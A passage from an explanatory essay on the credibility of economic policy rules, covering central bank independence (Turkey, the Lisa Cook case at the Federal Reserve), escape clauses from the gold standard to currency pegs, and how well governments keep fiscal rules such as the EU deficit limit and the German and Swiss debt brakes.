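After dismissing Çetinkaya, Erdoğan complained that the governor had ignored requests to cut interest rates. This showed Çetinkaya's successors that they risked dismissal if they refused to cut rates. Erdoğan later dismissed Ağbal two days after a large rate increase, and the lira fell by as much as 15 per cent when markets next opened.

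World energy prices explain only part of Turkey's inflation in 2022. The euro area faced the same energy prices, and its inflation peaked at a little over 10 per cent. Turkey's central bank cut interest rates while inflation was rising from 20 to 85 per cent, which is the opposite of what almost any theory of monetary policy recommends.

This differed somewhat from the inflation bias of the 1977 model, however. Erdoğan has long said openly that high interest rates cause inflation, rather than promising stable prices and then surprising people. As in the American case, a mistaken belief caused much of the damage, and political control prevented anyone at the bank from correcting it for long. Officials at an independent bank may not hold better beliefs, but a president has to persuade them before his theory becomes policy.

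Changing policy did not immediately restore trust either. Turkey's central bank raised its rate to 50 per cent in March 2024, but inflation reached 75 per cent that May. A model in Stokey's 2003 paper suggests one reason for such delays. Farsighted and short-sighted governments alternate at random in the model, and people cannot rule out the return of a short-sighted one. The farsighted government has to distort its own policy to offset their suspicion. People setting wages in Turkey in 2024 similarly had reason to wonder how long the new governor would last.

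### The inflation of 2021 to 2023

Independent central banks then faced their hardest test since the 1970s. As economies reopened after the Covid pandemic, demand recovered faster than supply, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 pushed up energy and food prices. American consumer price inflation reached 9.1 per cent in June 2022. In Britain, where the Bank of England had set interest rates for 25 years, inflation reached 11.1 per cent that October.

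Independence did not prevent this inflation. The Federal Reserve had expected it to pass and kept its interest rate near zero until March 2022, when inflation was already above 8 per cent. It then raised the rate to between 5.25 and 5.5 per cent by July 2023. The delay looks like a forecasting error, since there is little sign that officials wanted to use surprise inflation to raise employment.

Inflation came down quickly, reaching about 3 per cent in the United States by June 2023, and unemployment there stayed below 4 per cent throughout the previous year. When Volcker brought inflation down in the early 1980s, unemployment rose to 10.8 per cent. According to the theory of credibility, the difference lies in what people expected. In 1980 they had learned to expect high inflation, so wages kept rising until a deep recession stopped them. In 2022 people still expected inflation to return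 to normal within a few years, so it could fall without a deep recession.

Surveys partly support this account. *Three Stylized Facts About Inflation Expectations During the 2021-23 Inflation Surge* (Armantier, Koşar and colleagues, 2026) uses the New York Federal Reserve's monthly survey of American households. From 2014 until 2021, the typical household expected inflation of about 2.8 per cent, both over the next year and five years ahead. By June 2022 the one-year figure had risen by more than 4 percentage points. The three-year figure rose by no more than 1.7 points, and the five-year figure hardly moved.

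But households could have given such answers without trusting the central bank. Armantier and colleagues found that people blamed inflation on temporary shortages of goods and workers, and someone who thinks shortages are temporary will expect inflation to fade whatever the Federal Reserve does. The share of households expecting prices to fall outright three or five years ahead also rose sharply. Their answers help keep the median steady, even though they are not predicting that the bank will hit its 2 per cent target.

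It is also hard to credit the Federal Reserve because many of the shortages eased in 2022 and 2023, which would have reduced inflation without much unemployment even if the bank had been less trusted. The episode is therefore consistent with the theory of credibility but is not a very severe test of it. It does show that one bad forecast, followed by two years of high inflation, need not destroy a reputation built over four decades. Turkey, whose central bank few people trusted at the start of the same period, fared far worse, but its bank was also cutting rates while the others raised them.

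### The dispute over the Federal Reserve

In 2025 the American government began to test the legal protection of its central bank. The Federal Reserve's board has seven governors, who serve terms of up to fourteen years, and by law a president can remove them only "for cause". No president had ever fired one. President Trump wanted lower interest rates, and on 25 August 2025 he told Lisa Cook, a governor, that he was removing her. His stated reason was an allegation that she had committed mortgage fraud in 2021, before she joined the board. She denies it, and prosecutors have not charged her.

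Cook sued. A district court ordered on 9 September 2025 that she could stay in office during the case, and an appeals court refused to suspend that order six days later, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026). On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court also refused to suspend it, by five votes to four.

The Supreme Court rejected the government's argument that no court could review a president's reasons, and held that Trump should have given Cook notice of the charges and an opportunity to answer them. It also upheld the law that protects governors. On the same day, the court struck down similar protection for the Federal Trade Commission and held that presidents must generally be able to remove senior officials at will. The Federal Reserve is so far the only exception. The majority justified the exception by pointing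 to the First and Second Banks of the United States, which the early republic had deliberately kept at a distance from politicians.

The ruling protects governors less than it may seem to. The court did not decide whether the allegation against Cook would be a sufficient cause. It rejected the government's definition of "cause" as too lenient and Cook's as too strict. It said only that the threshold is "substantial" and depends partly on how serious the misconduct is and how closely it relates to a governor's duties. The required hearing also does not have to resemble a trial, and an exchange of written documents may be enough.

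On 9 October the White House tried to meet the new conditions by setting up a committee of inquiry, which will recommend whether there is cause to dismiss Cook. Its three members are Trump's chief economic adviser, his choice for labour secretary and an official he appointed to head another agency, according to ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026). In November Raw Story's *Trump sics 'committee of inquiry' on Lisa Cook after Supreme Court blocks firing* (2026) reported that both sides had asked the judge to put the lawsuit on hold. Cook's lawyer then refused to take part in the hearing, calling the committee a façade for a decision already made. The hearing is due on 14 December 2026, according to Talking Points Memo's *Fed Governor Lisa Cook Won't Attend 'Unfair Hearing'* (2026).

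If Trump dismisses Lisa Cook again, the courts will have to decide what counts as cause for removing a Federal Reserve governor. Their ruling will matter for all seven governors, because a president who could remove any of them over an old mortgage application would have little need to change the law to control the Fed.

The government also put pressure on Jerome Powell, who was chairman until May 2026. The Justice Department tried to investigate him over his testimony about the renovation of the bank's buildings. Rugaber (2026), in *Lawyers for Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook say White House hearing set up*, reports that a judge threw out the subpoenas and the department later dropped the case. Trump chose Kevin Warsh, a former governor, to succeed Powell, and the Senate confirmed him by 54 votes to 45 on 13 May (This Was News, *News on May 13, 2026*, 2026). Chairmen usually leave the board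 when their term as chairman ends, but Powell stayed on as a governor to help protect the institution, which denied Trump another vacancy.

Warsh had promised to use his own judgment, and in June the bank's rate-setting committee voted 12 to 0 against the cut that Trump wanted. Kuttner (2026), in *Kevin Warsh Decides Not to Be Trump's Toady*, took the vote as a sign that the new chairman would not take orders. But economic conditions could easily explain the vote, since the war on Iran that began in February had pushed up fuel prices and inflation was already well above target. A year in which the case for a cut was arguable would be a better test of Warsh's independence.

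By December the bank was moving further from what the president wanted. Inflation on its preferred measure was 3.8 per cent in October. Reuters' *NY Fed finds moderating expected inflation and anxiety over finances* (2026) reported on 7 December that the bank was almost certain to raise interest rates two days later, to between 4 and 4.25 per cent.

Households' inflation expectations have followed the price of fuel more closely than the dispute over the board. In the New York Federal Reserve's survey, expected inflation over the next year reached 3.9 per cent in October 2026 and fell to 3.5 per cent in November, as the fighting died down and petrol became cheaper. A University of Michigan survey showed a larger drop, from 4.7 to 3.7 per cent (Santos, 2026, *US Inflation Fear Eases to 3.7% in November*). Expected inflation five years ahead was 3 per cent in the New York survey, the same as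 for much of the year and only slightly above the 2.8 per cent that was normal before the pandemic.

The steady five-year figure is mildly reassuring, because it ought to have risen if most households thought the president was about to take control of interest rates and understood what that had done in Turkey. But few households follow lawsuits about central bank governors, and those that do have so far seen the courts keep Cook in her job and the committee vote against a cut. Household expectations have not yet been tested by a successful dismissal.

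## Rules with escape clauses, from the gold standard to currency pegs

If a war or a banking panic makes a strict rule very damaging to keep, the government will probably break it, and people who foresee this will never fully trust it. One answer is an escape clause, a stated condition under which the government may suspend the rule. But if the condition is vague, officials can blame an emergency whenever they break the rule, as Barro warned. Governments had long experience of this problem under the gold standard before 1914.

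### The gold standard in wartime

A country on the gold standard fixed the price of gold in its own currency and let anyone exchange banknotes for gold at that price. This right, called convertibility, limited how much money the authorities could create, because people could bring unwanted notes back for gold.

Bordo and Kydland (1992), in *The Gold Standard as a Rule*, argue that the leading countries followed this rule with an exception for major wars. A government at war could suspend convertibility and pay its bills partly with paper money and bonds. People understood that it would restore the old price of gold, or "parity", after the war and a period of adjustment.

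The promise to restore the old parity made wartime borrowing cheaper. Suppose the paper pound loses a fifth of its gold value during a war. Someone who then lends £100 in paper gives up gold worth £80 at the old price, but will get back £100 worth if the government restores the parity. Lenders who expect this will accept a lower interest rate. After the war, the government has a reason to return to gold at the pound's lower value, because that would cost taxpayers less and avoid a painful fall in prices. But lenders would remember this and demand higher interest rates in the next war.

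Britain suspended convertibility in February 1797, when a French invasion threatened and a run on the banks had drained the Bank of England's gold. The order recommended resuming payments that June, but the wars with France lasted until 1815 and the Bank kept asking for extensions. In 1810 a parliamentary committee proposed resuming within two years, even if the war continued. The government refused and disputed that the pound had lost value at all. It did not say that it needed the money for the war, because it feared that saying so would weaken confidence in the pound.

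After the war ended, the Bank obtained further delays in 1816 and 1818, which Bordo and Kydland count as discretion. In 1819 Parliament set a timetable for returning to the old parity by 1823. Falling prices had hurt farmers and Birmingham manufacturers, who wanted a lower parity, but the Bank resumed payments at the old one in 1821.

The United States had a harder time restoring gold convertibility. During the Civil War, Congress issued paper money called greenbacks, presuming that people would one day be able to exchange it for gold, but set no date. In 1866 it began to withdraw greenbacks, then stopped two years later because falling prices had caused an outcry. An outgoing Congress passed the Resumption Act by a single vote in 1875, and convertibility returned on 1 January 1879, more than thirteen years after the war.

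Investors' forecasts are the best evidence on whether people believed in the return to gold. Bonds payable in greenbacks yielded less than bonds payable in gold, so investors must have expected greenbacks to gain value. Bordo and Kydland cite work by Charles Calomiris, who compared these expectations with what happened between 1869 and 1878 and found errors close to zero in most half-years. One exception was early 1876, before an election in which one candidate opposed resumption. But this evidence begins four years after the war, and in 1869 Congress guaranteed that it would repay its bonds in gold. That law may have raised confidence more than any wartime understanding that the country would return to gold.

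### Why people believed the exception

A war is a good trigger for an escape clause because everyone can see it and a government is unlikely to start one to leave the gold standard. The old parity also gave people an exact way to judge whether the government had kept its word.

Governments that stayed off gold also paid more to borrow. Italy suspended convertibility in 1866 to pay for a war against Austria, then stayed off gold until 1883, largely because it kept running budget deficits. During those years, investors demanded more than 2 percentage points more interest on Italian bonds than on French ones. The premium fell to about zero while Italy was back on gold, and rose again when Italy left in 1894.

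Bordo and Kydland suggest that opponents of resumption in Britain in 1821 were weaker because few people could vote. In the United States, where many more men could vote, opponents of resumption almost won.

Fischer was less convinced, and thought that countries had sometimes left and rejoined the gold standard by discretion. His doubt is reasonable, because hardly any history could contradict the theory if every suspension that ends in a return counts as following the rule. Bordo and Kydland partly answer this objection by classifying long delays in returning as discretion.

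### Putting a price on breaking the rule

Governments can easily name war as an exception to a rule, but it is harder to list every other emergency in advance, such as commodity price jumps, financial panics and major inventions. In *Monetary Policy Strategies*, Flood and Isard (1988) proposed giving the central bank a simple rule that it could override at any time, but with a fixed personal penalty for the bankers, such as smaller bonuses or endless questioning by Congress. The bank would then override the rule only when a shock was large enough to justify the penalty.

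The invented economy from the discussion of conservative central bankers illustrates this. Society gives inflation and output equal weight and would like output to be 3 per cent above its natural level. Suppose now that nine years in ten bring a favourable shock of +1 and one year in ten brings an emergency shock of −9.

| | Inflation in an ordinary year | Inflation in an emergency | Average loss to society |
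|---|---|---|---|
| Zero inflation with no exceptions | 0% | 0% | 18 |
| Discretion every year | 2.5% | 7.5% | 22.5 |
| Zero inflation except in emergencies | 0% | 6.3% | 14.2 |
| Best plan if the bank could commit to it | −0.5% | 4.5% | 13.5 |

The escape clause does almost as well as the best possible plan. People allow for the chance of an emergency, so they expect average inflation of about 0.6 per cent. Given that expectation, overriding the rule would reduce society's loss by 3.5 in an ordinary year and by 80 in an emergency. If the bankers face a penalty of 8 for overriding the rule, they will do it only in emergencies.

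Flood and Isard found that a strict rule does better than a mixture of rule and discretion when the temptation to create surprise inflation is strong and shocks are small. The mixture also needs a clear rule. Many central banks had announced targets for money growth as wide ranges, or switched from one measure of money to another, which made it hard for a legislature to hold them to account. Unlike Rogoff, Flood and Isard wanted central bankers with ordinary preferences, because the penalty for overriding the rule already restrains them in normal times. They thought governments might have to find the right penalty by experiment.

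In 1992 the economist Susanne Lohmann combined an escape clause with Rogoff's conservative banker, by letting the government overrule the banker if it accepts a penalty. This power changes policy in emergencies even if the government never uses it. Suppose the penalty is 20, people expect inflation of 0.75 per cent, and a shock of −10 hits. The banker would prefer inflation of only 2.75 per cent, but the government would then gain 34 by overruling. The banker therefore raises inflation to 3.7 per cent, just enough that overruling is no longer worth the penalty. After a shock of −2 the government would gain only 6 by overruling, so the banker can ignore the threat.

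### How an escape clause can invite a crisis

The cost of 8 in the example deters the bank from overriding the rule in ordinary years only if people expect it to. Suppose instead that they expect the bank to override the rule every year, and therefore expect inflation of 3 per cent. If the bank then keeps inflation at zero in an ordinary year, output falls 2 per cent below its natural level. Overriding the rule would reduce society's loss by 12.5, which is more than 8, so the bank overrides it, as people expected. The average loss is then 22.5, which is higher than under a rule with no exceptions.

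Obstfeld (1991), in *Destabilizing Effects of Exchange-Rate Escape Clauses*, found this problem in a model of currency pegs, which are promises to hold a currency at a fixed value against another. Lowering that value, or devaluing, creates surprise inflation, and the government suffers a fixed political penalty each time it does so. In one example, the government devalues in 13.5 per cent of periods in the best outcome. But the same penalty also allows an outcome in which it devalues in about 45 per cent of periods, which is worse than never devaluing. In that outcome, unemployment is higher than in the best one even when the peg holds, because workers have already secured higher wages in case of a devaluation.

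A policymaker who is less inclined to offset unemployment is not necessarily safer. When Obstfeld assumed one, the model had three possible outcomes, and the worst was almost as bad as having no peg.

In the invented economy, raising the cost above 12.5 removes the bad outcome, and the bank still acts in an emergency if the cost is below 72. A real government would have to choose the cost without knowing these thresholds. Obstfeld thought this uncertainty made escape clauses look even worse.

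Some escape clauses may defeat the expectations that trigger them, unlike devaluation, which confirms them. In *Discouraging Deviant Behavior in Monetary Economics*, Christiano and Takahashi (2018) modeled a central bank that sets interest rates by a fixed formula. The model has several possible outcomes, and a particular escape clause removes the unwanted ones. With this kind of clause, the bank promises to switch to controlling the money supply if inflation leaves a stated range.

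### The European exchange-rate crisis of 1992

Obstfeld's paper came out in January 1991, when most members of the European Community had pegged their currencies to one another through the Exchange Rate Mechanism. Governments could change the pegs by agreement. They did so often until 1987 but hardly at all in the next five years.

After reunification in 1990, Germany raised interest rates to control inflation, and the other members of the European Exchange Rate Mechanism had to keep their own rates high to hold their pegs. Britain was in recession. On 16 September 1992, as investors sold pounds, the government raised its interest rate from 10 to 12 per cent and announced 15 per cent for the next day. It left the mechanism that evening, and Italy also left.

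This looks like Obstfeld's bad outcome. Doubts about the peg raised the interest rates needed to defend it, and higher rates made the defence more painful, which gave investors more reason to doubt the peg. But many economists thought that the pound was overvalued. If they were right, investors may only have brought forward a devaluation that was coming anyway.

France is a better example of a self-fulfilling attack, because its inflation was lower than Germany's. Investors sold the franc repeatedly, and in August 1993 governments let most currencies in the mechanism move by 15 per cent either side of their pegs instead of 2.25 per cent. By the end of the year the franc was back inside its old limits, even though France no longer had to keep it there, which suggests that the old value was sustainable.

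The mechanism's escape clause was weaker than the gold standard's. A government could request a devaluation without a war or any other visible emergency, and nobody expected it to restore the old rate afterwards. Each devaluation therefore gave investors reason to expect another.

### Argentina's currency board, 1991 to 2002

Argentina tried a rule with no escape clause. After inflation exceeded 2,000 per cent in 1990, a 1991 law fixed the currency to the US dollar, soon at one peso to the dollar, and required the central bank to hold reserves against the money it issued. Economists call this arrangement a currency board. By 1994 inflation was below 5 per cent.

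Cukierman, Kiguel and Liviatan (1992), in *How Much to Commit to an Exchange Rate Rule*, argue that abandoning an exchange rate commitment does more harm the stronger the commitment is, and that this is a main reason policymakers avoid strong ones. In Argentina, the potential harm grew as people came to rely on the peg. Banks made most of their loans in dollars, so a devaluation would ruin borrowers who earned pesos.

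A recession began in Argentina in 1998. Brazil, a major trading partner, let its currency fall in January 1999, and the dollar, to which the peso was pegged, was rising against other currencies, so Argentine goods became expensive abroad. Under the peg, Argentina could become competitive again only if wages and prices fell, which was slow. By late 2001 unemployment was about 18 per cent. When people rushed to withdraw their savings, the government limited withdrawals. Riots followed, the president resigned, and the government stopped paying its debts. In January 2002 Congress abolished the peg. Within six months a dollar cost almost four pesos, and output fell by 11 per cent that year.

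In Flood and Isard's model, a higher penalty for breaking a rule means that policymakers break it only after larger shocks. The same was true of Argentina's currency peg, but much of the penalty there fell on depositors, borrowers and employers. Obstfeld had warned that a good escape clause needs a penalty that falls only on the policymaker, such as a cut in salary.

Argentina was not necessarily wrong to leave an escape clause out of its peg in 1991. After such high inflation, few people would have trusted a peg that the government could suspend, and the strict peg brought a decade of low inflation. But the government had no plan for ending the peg, so it had to devise one while the banks were failing.

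### When only the policymaker can see the emergency

A central bank may know things about the economy that nobody else can check, so if it says that a shock justifies more inflation, people cannot tell whether it is honest. In *The Optimal Degree of Discretion in Monetary Policy*, Athey, Atkeson and Kehoe (2005) found that the best rule in that case is for society to cap inflation and let the bank do as it likes below the cap.

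In their main example, each year has an ideal inflation rate that only the bank can see. The bank wants inflation close to this ideal but, as in Barro and Gordon's model, a higher natural rate of unemployment strengthens its temptation to create surprise inflation. The table applies the model to an invented case in which the ideal rate is equally likely to be anywhere between −8 and 8 per cent.

| Natural rate of unemployment | Best cap on inflation | Share of years in which the cap restrains the bank |
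|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.2% | 21% |
| 3% | 2.0% | 50% |
| 6% | 0.7% | 82% |
| 8% or more | 0% | 100% |

The cap falls as the temptation grows. In the last row the bank has no discretion at all, and inflation is zero every year.

A more sophisticated rule might allow high inflation this year in return for tighter limits later. Athey and colleagues show that this is not worthwhile if the probabilities of different shocks meet a fairly standard condition. The tighter limits would discourage false claims, but they would hurt society as well as the bank. The cap is for ordinary years, and they treat opt-out clauses for rare events separately, remarking that "everyone agrees on the need for these".

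Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006) reached a similar answer for saving and government spending in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*. They studied a person who wants to save but knows he will be tempted to spend, and who may also have a good reason to spend that nobody else can verify. Under certain conditions, the best rule sets a minimum level of saving and leaves him free to save more. For a government that likes spending more than its citizens do, the equivalent is a spending cap. The people who most want to spend get no extra freedom, because they would overspend whatever their circumstances.

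Ambrus and Egorov's *Comment on "Commitment vs. Flexibility"* corrected part of this analysis. It showed that the best arrangement can include wasting money, for instance through a fine that benefits nobody, because this makes a false claim of need less attractive. A simple cap is therefore not always best, even in this model.

Amador and colleagues also point out that the difficulty comes from private information. If outsiders could verify the need for spending, a contract could specify how much to spend in each case. Halac and Yared (2016), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility with Costly Verification*, studied the intermediate case, where an audit can verify the need but costs something. If audits are cheap enough, the best rule combines a cap with an escape clause. The policymaker chooses freely below the cap and can exceed it only by requesting an audit that confirms the need. If audits cost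 more, Halac and Yared found that it may be better to require them only for mid-sized requests.

International trade rules already resemble this. Members of the World Trade Organization may set any tariff up to a negotiated cap, but must show that circumstances justify going above it (Beshkar and Bond, 2017, *Cap and Escape in Trade Agreements*).

All these rules require someone who can enforce the cap. In later work on government budgets, Halac and Yared assumed that a government can always break a rule and faces only limited penalties for doing so. They found that the best rule is generally a limit on the deficit, with the largest available penalty for any breach. If the penalties are weak and extreme shocks are rare, society should set a limit that it expects the government to break in the worst years. Breaking the limit and accepting the penalty then works much like Flood and Isard's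 escape clause.

### Four conditions for a workable exception

This theory and history suggest four conditions for an escape clause that does not make the rule meaningless. First, people other than the policymaker can verify the trigger. They can verify a war, but not a central bank's private judgement that the economy needs help. If they cannot verify the trigger, a cap is safer than an exception.

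The trigger for an escape clause should also be outside the policymaker's control. Italy's war with Austria ended in 1866, but the government's own deficits then kept the country off gold for most of two decades. Investors should not be able to activate the clause either. If heavy selling of a currency is enough to justify devaluing it, a rumour that prompts investors to sell can lead to a devaluation.

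The policymaker must face a penalty for using the escape clause. In the invented economy, a penalty of 8 is enough to stop overrides in ordinary years while people trust the bank, but it must exceed 12.5 when they don't. A government should therefore allow for a loss of trust when it sets the penalty.

Finally, the clause should state how and when the rule will return. Britain's Parliament set a timetable in 1819, and the Bank of England met it early. The American greenback laws set no date for the return, and politicians fought over it for a decade.

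Meeting these conditions does not guarantee success. Britain and France both suspended convertibility in the First World War, intending to return at the old parity. After rapid inflation, France went back to gold in 1928 at a small fraction of the franc's former value. Britain restored the old parity in 1925, but this required a painful fall in prices, and it left gold for good in 1931. The war had raised prices so much that neither country could sustain the promised return to the old parity.

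## 1985 to 2026: fiscal rules and how often governments keep them

Wars and crises lead governments to break promises about both money and borrowing, but governments often borrow more than they promised in quiet years too. Many have therefore adopted fiscal rules, which are standing numerical limits on deficits, debt or public spending. Alonso, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) report in *Fiscal Rules and Fiscal Councils* that 122 economies had at least one such rule by the end of 2024.

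### Why governments borrow too much

Deficit bias is the tendency of governments to borrow more than they would have chosen in advance. In *A Positive Theory of Fiscal Deficits and Government Debt*, Alesina and Tabellini (1990) trace it to elections. In their model, two parties with different priorities alternate in office. A party that may lose the next election borrows to pay for what it wants now, which leaves its opponents less to spend on what they want.

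Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government receives 100 in each of two years. It can borrow interest-free in the first year and must repay in the second. One party cares only about defence and the other only about schools, and each values its own kind of spending at the square root of the amount. A governing party sure of staying in office would spend 100 each year. A governing party with an even chance of losing does best to borrow 60. It then spends 160 in the first year, worth 12.6 to it, and has an even chance of spending 40 in the second, worth 6.3. Its expected total is 15.8, compared with 15 if it does not borrow.

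Before the first election, neither party knows who will win, and both would prefer a ban on borrowing. If each party has an even chance of winning each election, it can expect 10 over the two years with balanced budgets, but only 9.5 if the first winner borrows 60. Once a party has won, it no longer wants the ban. Alesina and Tabellini found that debt is higher when the parties disagree more and when the government is more likely to lose office.

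A government may also borrow because spending now is tempting. Suppose it gives this year's spending twice the weight of spending in any later year. It will want to borrow this year and balance the budget from next year on. But when next year comes, that year's spending counts double, so the government wants to borrow again. This is a purer case of time inconsistency than the election model, because the same government abandons its own plan. *The Political Economy of Budget Deficits* (Alesina and Perotti, 1995) lists several other explanations, including voters who misjudge the cost of borrowing, coalition governments, and interests spread across different regions.

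Deficit bias, unlike inflation bias, does not depend on surprising anyone. A central bank that people expect to inflate gets the inflation without the extra jobs, but a party that borrows for defence gets its defence spending even if everybody saw the debt coming. Later governments and taxpayers bear much of the cost, so reputation is a weaker restraint on borrowing. Lenders can demand higher interest from a government they distrust, but Acalin, Alonso and colleagues (2025) note in *Fiscal Guardrails against Rising Debt and Looming Spending Pressures* that this pressure weakened during the long period of low interest rates before the pandemic. Delegation is also harder, because few voters would let a committee of experts decide who pays and who benefits.

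### The American deficit targets of 1985

In December 1985 the US Congress passed the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act, which set annual deficit targets that fell to zero in fiscal year 1991. If forecasts put the deficit more than $10 billion above the target, the law required automatic cuts across many programmes. Its supporters hoped the threat of such crude cuts would push Congress and the president to agree on better ones.

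| Fiscal year | Target set in 1985 | Target set in 1987 | Actual deficit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | $172 billion | | $221 billion |
| 1987 | $144 billion | | $150 billion |
| 1988 | $108 billion | $144 billion | $155 billion |
| 1989 | $72 billion | $136 billion | $153 billion |
| 1990 | $36 billion | $100 billion | $221 billion |
| 1991 | $0 | $64 billion | $269 billion |

The deficit exceeded the target every year. In 1986 the Supreme Court struck down the original procedure for ordering the cuts, because it relied on an official whom Congress could remove. Congress fixed the procedure in 1987, but also raised the targets and moved the deadline for a balanced budget back to 1993.

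Compliance with the law also depended on the forecast deficit rather than the actual one. An optimistic forecast could satisfy the law, and nothing happened if the deficit then turned out larger. Congress even moved a military payday from one fiscal year to another to improve the figures.

By the autumn of 1990, a recession and the cost of rescuing failed savings banks had raised the deficit so much that the law would have required more than $80 billion of cuts. Congress instead replaced the deficit targets with the Budget Enforcement Act of 1990, which capped the spending Congress approves each year and required it to pay for tax cuts and new benefits with savings elsewhere. Congress controls these decisions directly, whereas the deficit also depends on the state of the economy.

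The new rules worked better for several years, and the budget was in surplus by 1998, though much of the improvement was due to a long economic boom. Once there was a surplus, Congress found ways to avoid the caps. For example, it classified the cost of the 2000 census as emergency spending, although the constitution requires a census every ten years.

### The European Union's 3 per cent limit

Governments that share a currency are more tempted to borrow. Von Hagen and Wolff (2006) explain in *What do deficits tell us about debt?* that high public debt puts pressure on a central bank to create inflation, and that in a currency union every member bears part of the cost of one government's debt. The Maastricht Treaty therefore limited deficits to 3 per cent of a country's annual output (GDP) and debt to 60 per cent. The Stability and Growth Pact of 1997 added a procedure that could end in fines.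 The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes each step, but ministers from the member governments decide.

By 2003 France and Germany had exceeded the 3 per cent deficit limit, and the Commission proposed moving them closer to fines. On 25 November the finance ministers, some of whom could expect to need the same leniency later, declined. The European Court of Justice annulled the conclusions the ministers had adopted instead, but it could not make them approve the Commission's proposals.

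Governments then changed the rules repeatedly. A reform in 2005 made more allowance for recessions, and another in 2011 added a limit on spending growth and a required pace of debt reduction. In 2016 the ministers found that Spain and Portugal had done too little to reduce their deficits, then set both fines at zero. In March 2020 the EU suspended the limits because of the pandemic and kept them suspended until the end of 2023.

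The 2024 reform gave each country its own spending path, lasting four or seven years, and relaxed the debt rule. Under the old rule, a country with debt of 140 per cent of GDP had to reduce the excess over 60 per cent by a twentieth each year, or 4 points of GDP. From 2025 a fall of 1 point is enough, according to the definitions in the *Compliance Tracker*, a database kept by the secretariat of the European Fiscal Board, the EU's advisory body on budgets.

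In 2025 the EU let governments exceed their spending paths by up to 1.5 per cent of GDP a year until 2028 to pay for defence. In September 2026 Italy became the 19th country to ask for this exemption, according to Xinhua's *European Commission backs Italy's bid for defense, energy spending flexibility* (2026). By then the EU had extended it to some spending on energy security, within the same overall ceiling. The exemption has a cap and an end date, which many escape clauses lack, but the EU widened its purpose after only about a year.

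Compliance with the EU's fiscal rules is now a poor guide to a country's deficit. Belgium's spending is due to grow by 3.1 per cent in 2027, above its limit of 2.5 per cent, but the defence exemption covers the difference, as The Brussels Times reports in *European Commission sets up debt-and-deficit talks with Belgium for next Spring* (2026). The Commission therefore counts Belgium as compliant, even though it forecasts a deficit of 5.7 per cent of GDP in 2028. It forecasts the same deficit for France, whose 2027 budget it also judged compliant. Germany, with much lower debt, was "at risk of non-compliance", according to The Brussels Times' *EU forecasts sharp fiscal challenges by 2027, urges action on skills shortages* (2026).

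The EU has never fined a member state or suspended its funds for an excessive deficit. In November 2026 the Commission put eight of the ten open procedures on hold (ACTMedia, *European Commission suspends procedure on excessive deficit in Romania's case*, 2026). But it proposed steps against Bulgaria and Hungary that could lead to sanctions, according to Anadolu Agency's *AB'de 13 ülkenin bütçe disiplini mercek altında* (2026).

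### The German and Swiss debt brakes

Germany wrote a stricter rule, the debt brake, into its constitution in 2009. From 2016 it limited the federal government's deficit to 0.35 per cent of GDP, after allowing for the business cycle, and from 2020 it barred the states from running such deficits at all. Parliament could suspend the limit in a natural disaster or other emergency outside the government's control, but had to adopt a plan for repaying the extra debt. Public debt fell from more than 80 per cent of GDP in 2010 to about 60 per cent in 2019, helped by steady growth and very low interest rates.

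The German parliament suspended the debt brake in 2020 and in each of the next three years. In November 2023 the Constitutional Court ruled that the government could not move €60 billion of unused pandemic borrowing rights into a climate fund. The ruling left a shortfall in the budget, and the governing coalition broke up a year later in a dispute over how to cover it.

In March 2025 parliament amended the brake. It exempted defence spending above 1 per cent of GDP, allowed the states to borrow a little, and created a €500 billion infrastructure fund outside the limit. The constitutional amendment needed a two-thirds majority. Parties that had not agreed to it had just won enough seats to block it in the new parliament, so the old parliament voted before the new one met.

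The debt brake thus constrained a government that wanted to get round it, but a government with the support of two thirds of parliament could amend it. The amendment may still have been wise, because Russia's war in Ukraine and doubts about American protection had made defence more urgent, and many economists thought the brake had held back public investment for years. According to n-tv's *Kommission zur Reform der Schuldenbremse kann sich offenbar nicht einigen* (2026), a commission on further reform could not agree and was due to give the finance minister three separate proposals. The governing parties were also divided, as the Stuttgarter Zeitung reported in *Schwarz-Rot* (2026) that July.

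Switzerland's debt brake has lasted longer without such a change. About 85 per cent of voters approved it in 2001, and it took effect in 2003. It caps federal spending at expected revenue, adjusted for the business cycle. If expected revenue is 80 and output is 2 per cent below its trend, the government can spend about 81.6. If it overspends, it must make up the difference in later years. Federal debt fell from about 130 billion francs in 2005 to less than 100 billion in 2019. During the pandemic the government borrowed heavily under an exception for extraordinary events, and parliament then gave it until 2035 to make up the shortfall.

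### How often governments stay within their limits

Most countries' records are closer to the EU's than to Switzerland's. Alonso and colleagues found that between 2004 and 2024, countries with fiscal rules exceeded their deficit limits 47 per cent of the time and their debt limits 44 per cent of the time. Some of these cases were not breaches, because the government had lawfully suspended the rule or the limit applied only from a future date. Acalin and colleagues put average compliance at about 60 per cent.

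The pandemic explains only part of this. From 2009 to 2019, about 20 per cent of advanced economies and 40 per cent of emerging ones exceeded their deficit limits. Rules often specify what can trigger an escape clause but not how long it can last, and governments often extended suspensions for three or four years after the worst of the pandemic had passed. More than two thirds of countries with fiscal rules changed them between 2020 and 2024, and nearly half loosened their targets.

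The European Fiscal Board's database records whether countries complied with four EU rules, on deficits, debt, spending growth and the budget balance after allowing for the business cycle. It ignores legal exceptions and applies the newer rules to earlier years too. From 1998 to 2021, countries complied in just over half of all cases. The rate was two thirds or more in Sweden, Denmark and Estonia, but one third or less in France, Italy, Greece and Portugal.

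Compliance can also look best while fiscal risks are growing. In 2007 more than 80 per cent of EU countries met the deficit and debt rules, because a boom had raised their tax revenue. Few kept within the limit on spending growth, which depends less on temporary revenue. When the financial crisis cut revenue, deficits that had looked safe grew quickly.

### Rules and the voters who adopt them

As with central bank independence, researchers who compare countries may mistake the effect of voters' preferences for the effect of a fiscal rule. The 85 per cent of Swiss voters who approved the debt brake presumably already disliked public debt.

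*Do Fiscal Rules Constrain Fiscal Policy?* (Heinemann, Moessinger and Yeter, 2018) combines the results of 30 studies. Taken at face value, the studies suggest that fiscal rules restrain budgets. But the analysis found that studies tended to exaggerate the effect if they did not account for the possibility that thrifty countries are more likely to adopt rules. It also found signs that studies reporting an effect were more likely to be published. After correction for both biases, the effect was no longer statistically significant by the usual standards.

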